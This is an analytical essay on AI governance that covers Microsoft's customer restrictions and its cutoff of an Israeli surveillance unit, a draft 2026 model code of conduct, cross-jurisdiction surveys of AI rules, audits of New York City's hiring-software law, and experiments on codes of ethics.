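Microsoft has since turned its California refusal into a general rule. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers of its AI services prohibits police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Its examples, body-worn and dashboard cameras on patrol, almost exactly match the project that Microsoft turned down. Edmonton's trial of Axon body cameras would have broken this rule if it had used Microsoft's AI services.

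The code also bans face recognition "by or for" state and local police departments in the United States, whatever kind of camera they use. This ban goes well beyond the original case. It doesn't mention federal agencies or prisons, so it does not rule out the kind of prison sale that Microsoft had approved. The review was only partly responsible for the ban, because during the protests of June 2020 Microsoft, like IBM and Amazon, had promised to limit sales to police.

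Microsoft's Face service used to score photographs for emotions such as anger and happiness. In June 2022 the company announced that it was retiring this feature, along with others that guessed a person's age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft's stated reasons were that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that a facial expression may not mean the same thing in every region or group, and that the feature raised privacy concerns.

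The standard helped here because it requires systems to be "fit for purpose". If evidence shows that a system doesn't do what it is supposed to do, the team must fix the problem, discontinue the system, or withdraw the claimed use and warn customers. This is an open standard, but applying it to emotion recognition raised the same objection for nearly every customer. The 2025 code now forbids customers to infer emotions from faces, movements or speech patterns. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it also covers call centres that analyse their customers' moods. In 2022, Microsoft left itself an exception for an app that describes the world to blind people.

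For other products, the review led to a permit system in which customers have to apply and show that they have an acceptable use. Microsoft (2022) restricted access this way after a sensitive-use review of software that can imitate a particular person's voice, and then applied similar controls to face recognition. The table compares these decisions with the terms that bound customers by 2025.

| Subject | Earlier decision | Customer terms by April 2025 |
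|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on patrol | Refused to a California force | Banned for police everywhere if in real time on mobile cameras |
| Face recognition in a prison | Allowed for one American prison | No specific ban, but identifying people by face needs Microsoft's approval |
| Emotion recognition from faces | Retired for general use in 2022 | Banned, including from speech |
| Imitating a person's voice | Restricted to approved customers | Banned without that person's consent |

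Reviewers judged particular projects before Microsoft set fixed limits on whole categories, which is the opposite of replacement. This order also fits Kaplow's argument that rules are more efficient for questions that keep coming up. Microsoft has a further reason to write rules because it can review a custom project but can't review every company that rents its software online.

Microsoft can change the code at any time, as Google could with its list, and it decides for itself whether to cut off a customer that breaks the code. The code also contains many looser requirements, such as "appropriate human oversight" of consequential decisions.

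### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft enforced a fixed limit against a powerful customer. It disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The order of events matters for deciding who deserves the credit:

1. In April and May 2025, employees disrupted company events in protest at its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.
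2. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The system had been running since 2022.
3. On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review led by the law firm Covington & Burling.
4. Later that month, protesters set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied Smith's office. The company fired several employees.
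5. On 25 September Smith announced that the review, which was still going on, had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services.

The press investigation was clearly decisive. Employees had protested for months without changing the outcome, although their protests probably made the August report harder to ignore.

The fixed term made the decision easier once the facts came out. Microsoft had to decide only whether a customer was carrying out mass surveillance of civilians, without weighing Israel's security against Palestinians' privacy or judging the war as a whole. Storing the calls of much of a population is a very clear example of such surveillance. The term also gave Microsoft grounds for a narrow response, and the company kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

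A supplier also needs to keep the power to enforce such a term. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Google and Amazon had agreed in the Nimbus contract not to cut off Israeli agencies, even if the agencies broke the companies' terms of service. If that is right, the same prohibition in their standard terms would not have let them cut off an agency that broke it.

But the term had been in place the whole time the unit was storing calls, and it did not prevent the storage. Unit 8200 reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the article and planned to use Amazon instead. As with the police, Microsoft's refusal may have changed little except the supplier.

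### Why the review missed it

Listening to a population's phone calls plainly meets the human rights trigger for a sensitive-use review. The process didn't catch it, likely for several reasons.

The Responsible AI Standard applies to AI systems, and storing audio files does not involve AI. If the unit began mainly as a storage customer, the review may never have applied to the most important part of the arrangement. The unit also used AI services, but these were available to other customers, and the review concentrates on what Microsoft builds rather than on how each customer later uses it.

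The process also depends on employees to submit cases. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit to build a secure, separate area within Azure, so some staff knew the project was unusual, though they may not have known what the recordings were. Senior executives reportedly worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open during the earlier inquiry.

Privacy was a more legitimate obstacle. Microsoft promises not to read what its customers store, and most customers would be alarmed if it did. Smith said the second review had not looked at the ministry's content either. It relied on Microsoft's own business records, including emails and figures on how much storage and AI the ministry was using.

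This makes the failure in May harder to excuse, because the company presumably had most of those records already. The main difference in August was that journalists had told the reviewers what to look for. A routine check of very large government accounts might have raised the same questions years earlier without anyone opening a file. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblowing policy to cover concerns about AI, which should help if an employee knows what a customer is doing and is willing to report it.

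### The 2026 code of conduct

Microsoft has also begun writing fixed limits for its models. Microsoft AI opened a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation on 14 September, covering the MAI models it develops in-house. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that these models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight.

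The draft ranks the code above the instructions of the business deploying the model, and those instructions above the user's preferences. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) notes that a model is supposed to fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code. The word "meaningfully" leaves some room for judgement, but customers cannot waive the prohibitions by paying or by writing different instructions.

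Microsoft was not yet using the draft code to train its models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. It described the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models currently behave.

The code governs how a MAI model behaves, including inside a customer's product, but it does not govern the customer. It leaves contracts and service terms unchanged, and it does not cover other companies' models just because Microsoft hosts them. If an army stored phone calls on Azure and transcribed them with another developer's model, the code would not apply, because neither step uses a MAI model. Microsoft would have to rely on its customer terms, as it did in 2025, and would again need a way to find out that the customer had broken them.

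## Surveys, audits and experiments on many frameworks

Most of the cases so far are well known, so a pattern among them may not hold for other frameworks. Some researchers have counted what many documents contain, or checked whether employers across a city obey the same law. Others have run experiments on how people respond to written rules.

### Early counts of guidelines

Early surveys mostly counted principles. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, but no principle appeared in all 84. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues made a similar comparison of 200 documents and found that almost all were voluntary.

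Binding frameworks were evidently rare, but the 2019 result arose because Jobin and colleagues had searched for guidelines without legal force. The counts also provide little information about firm limits. Under transparency, a company that promised transparency and banned weapons work would have counted the same as one that only promised transparency.

### Twenty jurisdictions in 2026

Schwab and colleagues' work is more useful here because they counted individual provisions instead of whole documents. In June and July 2026 they read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their detection, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 such provisions in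 101 documents, and only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

The total includes 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, such as scraping faces from the internet, 24 forbid a capability, such as self-replication, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome whatever the system's design. A regulator can test for a capability before a model's release, but can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody misuses a system. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 defines a measurable level of capability at which it takes effect, so governments have not solved the problem the AI companies had when they tried to write thresholds.

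The figure of 127 probably overstates the number of real limits. Many of the prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan are closer to process requirements, because an organisation complies by taking certain steps against a harm, even if the harm occurs. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates mostly use the word "should".

Frameworks vary widely in their wording on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Emirati ethics documents are the most categorical, opposing AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, but they are not binding. New South Wales, Australia, has limits on self-replication and calls for a switch that can stop a system in real time. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a process that can end in a duty not to proceed.

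Jurisdictions with only two or three prohibitions nearly always made them absolute. The EU has 29, and 90 percent of them are conditional. A legislature that regulates a subject in detail probably finds more cases where it wants an exception, as the EU did with live face recognition. If so, a shift from absolute to conditional limits may be a sign that a government has started to take a subject seriously rather than that its commitment has weakened.

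### Who would notice a breach

Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Of those that mention detection, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and another 30 percent don't name the monitor. Only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, name somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan or an accredited certification body in Dubai's financial district.

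Absolute prohibitions are the least likely to name a detection mechanism. Of the 39 in the sample, 27 (69 percent) name none. The overall figure implies that about half of the other 88 prohibitions also name none. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to where governments put each kind of rule. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or reputation. Conditional bans are mostly in administrative systems that already have supervisors.

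The gap matters less for some crimes than for others. A criminal law against sexual images of children doesn't need to name a monitor, because police already investigate that crime and people who come across the images can report them. But someone whom an agency has secretly profiled may never find out, and so never complain. San Francisco's annual reports on police surveillance disclosed forbidden searches that a complaints system would probably have missed, because the people in the photographs didn't know about the searches.

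The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models. It also excludes all military and national security rules, companies' voluntary commitments and court rulings. Of the cases examined earlier, only the EU's AI Act is clearly within its scope. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions for variety, not at random, and they warn against generalising from them.

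They also coded what each text requires, not what people do in response, and their interviews suggest the two can differ a lot. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. Both documents would look weak if judged by their number of binding provisions.

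The mapping shows that firm, binding limits on general-purpose AI were uncommon in these jurisdictions in July 2026. Because it covers only one point in time, it cannot show whether flexible processes replaced such limits. Governments may have considered limits and dropped them, or never proposed any.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing AI, 90 of which involve organisations assessing themselves. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, also doesn't define a failing result, though it requires an independent auditor. It is the best-studied process requirement of this kind because employers must publish the results.

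The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. Suppose the software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 18 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the software, although a rejected candidate might still sue under other laws.

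The employer also decides whether the law applies. Software is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could rank the same candidates with the same program, and only one might need an audit. US federal agencies have similar discretion to classify their hiring software as merely supporting decisions.

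*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers were using this freedom. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no report might not use such software, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its software. It might also have hidden a bad result, or posted the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer is complying. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law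 did not apply to them.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

### Why employers might not publish

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why. The employer may simply have stopped using the software in New York.

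An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A federal discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit would be evidence in it. Discrimination law is a firmer limit than anything in Local Law 144, but it may have discouraged the disclosure that would help enforce it. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour protecting employers from liability for what they disclose could reduce this conflict. They would also define the covered software by what it does, so that an employer could not escape the law by describing its decisions differently.

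A longer search gave a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants. Such software doesn't always score candidates, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

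Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide bias in the audits that employers did publish. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 400 don't state their sex. Among the rest, the software advances 150 of 300 men and 126 of 300 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.84. Now suppose the other 400 are 200 men and 200 women, and the software advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The true ratio is 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold, but the audit would report 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the tools could often fail the four-fifths rule once the missing people were counted.

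Combining jobs can have a similar effect, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) raises this problem with the city's official guidance. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and the software advances 50 men and 30 women for one and 30 men and 50 women for the other. The group selected less often has a ratio of 0.6 in each job. If the auditor combines the jobs, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, and the ratio is 1.0.

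### The state's audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. This method doesn't suit the law well, because candidates rejected by software rarely know that it was used, let alone whether it needed an audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the system for enforcing New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. State auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's information line, and 75 percent were misdirected and never reached the department. The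 department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

The audit is stronger evidence than the website searches because the auditors could examine how the department worked, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not cover them. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. If it does this, it could start checking employers' claims that the law doesn't cover them.

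State auditors found related weaknesses in how New York City governs its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson answered that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record number may reflect better reporting, or only greater use of AI.

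Local Law 144 left the existing bans on discrimination in force, so it is not an example of replacement. It shows how little a process requirement can achieve when the organisation decides whether the process applies, no result counts as a failure and the enforcer rarely checks compliance. Detroit's court-enforced rules on face recognition are also largely procedural but much stricter, which suggests that these details matter more than whether a rule is procedural.

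One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use hiring software for New York jobs in order to comply with the law, though it used the software elsewhere. The researchers thought the law was most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they needed the software at all. They also pointed out that using less software may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too.

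### Showing developers a code of ethics

Without outside enforcement, a framework can change things only by influencing the people who build and approve systems. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, has such an influence.

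The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered 11 scenarios, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In one scenario, a developer could copy work data onto a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office.

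The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked the students' use of the website to see who had looked at the material. Excluding the two students who apparently had not looked at it did not change the result.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code (35 of 49) chose the first action, compared with 50 percent of those who did not (28 of 56). A gap that size in one of 11 scenarios can easily arise by chance, so McNamara and colleagues were right not to draw a conclusion from it. But a study would normally need almost 400 people in each group to reliably detect a change from 50 to 60 percent, even in a single scenario.

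The comparison was also demanding, because the people who did not see the code had still heard that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether the text of a code adds anything to that message, not whether a company with a code behaves better than one that never mentions ethics.

Earlier experiments in other fields, mainly business, had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They based their own design on one of those two, from 1998. There appears to be no published replication with people who build or approve AI systems.

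A news story may have had more influence than the code of ethics. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to be willing. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

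### Specific and general rules

The ACM code consists mostly of broad principles, so its apparent lack of effect may not extend to a list of forbidden acts. Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, compared specific rules with general ones across five studies. Specific rules did more to promote ethical decisions, although general rules had some effect.

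Mulder and colleagues explain the difference by rationalisation. Suppose a company tells its engineers to "respect customers' privacy", and one of them wants to train a model on customers' private messages. She can tell herself that she has removed the names, that the model will help the customers, and that this is respectful enough. If the rule is "do not train models on private messages", she would still be breaking it, whatever she told herself. They ruled out two other explanations: that people feared punishment more under a specific rule, and that people did not see how the general rule applied.

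This supports the case for fixed lines, but a specific rule can still allow exceptions. "Do not train models on private messages unless the privacy officer agrees" is as specific as the same rule without the exception, but an engineer under pressure might try to get the officer to agree. The experiments studied individuals' choices, so they can't show how often the officer would give in.

People who write instructions for AI appear to use specific wording naturally. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files that developers had written to guide AI coding agents, in 8,893 projects on the software site GitHub. They used a language model to find statements related to ethics, then analysed 702 of them by hand. The statements fell into 30 categories and were concrete rules for the agent, not abstract principles.

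The rules mostly protect people who work on the software, such as its developers and maintainers, whereas public frameworks aim to protect society and the software's users. Developers therefore wrote specific rules about problems they face themselves. This is another count of texts, and nobody has tested whether the agents follow the instructions. However, these texts are much closer to daily work than a company's published principles.

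### Deployment decisions

None of this research directly measures how frameworks affect organisations' deployment decisions. Counts of provisions show how governments worded their rules, and the New York studies mostly show who published an audit. The experiments measured what individuals chose without pressure from customers, deadlines or managers. In practice, a company may build a project that its engineer rejected on a questionnaire, or a colleague may stop one that the engineer accepted.

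Researchers could run a better study by giving 40 review panels the same 25 proposals. Half the panels would use a list of banned uses and the rest an open standard, and researchers would tell some panels in each group that an important customer was waiting. This would measure how far such pressure weakens a panel's judgement and whether a list protects against it. The panels would know that nobody would build what they approved, so the pressure would be milder than in a real company.

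Records of real decisions would be more convincing. If Microsoft released the outcomes of its sensitive-use reviews with customers' names removed, researchers could check whether teams stopped proposing a use once the company banned it, and whether reviewers had approved similar projects before the ban.
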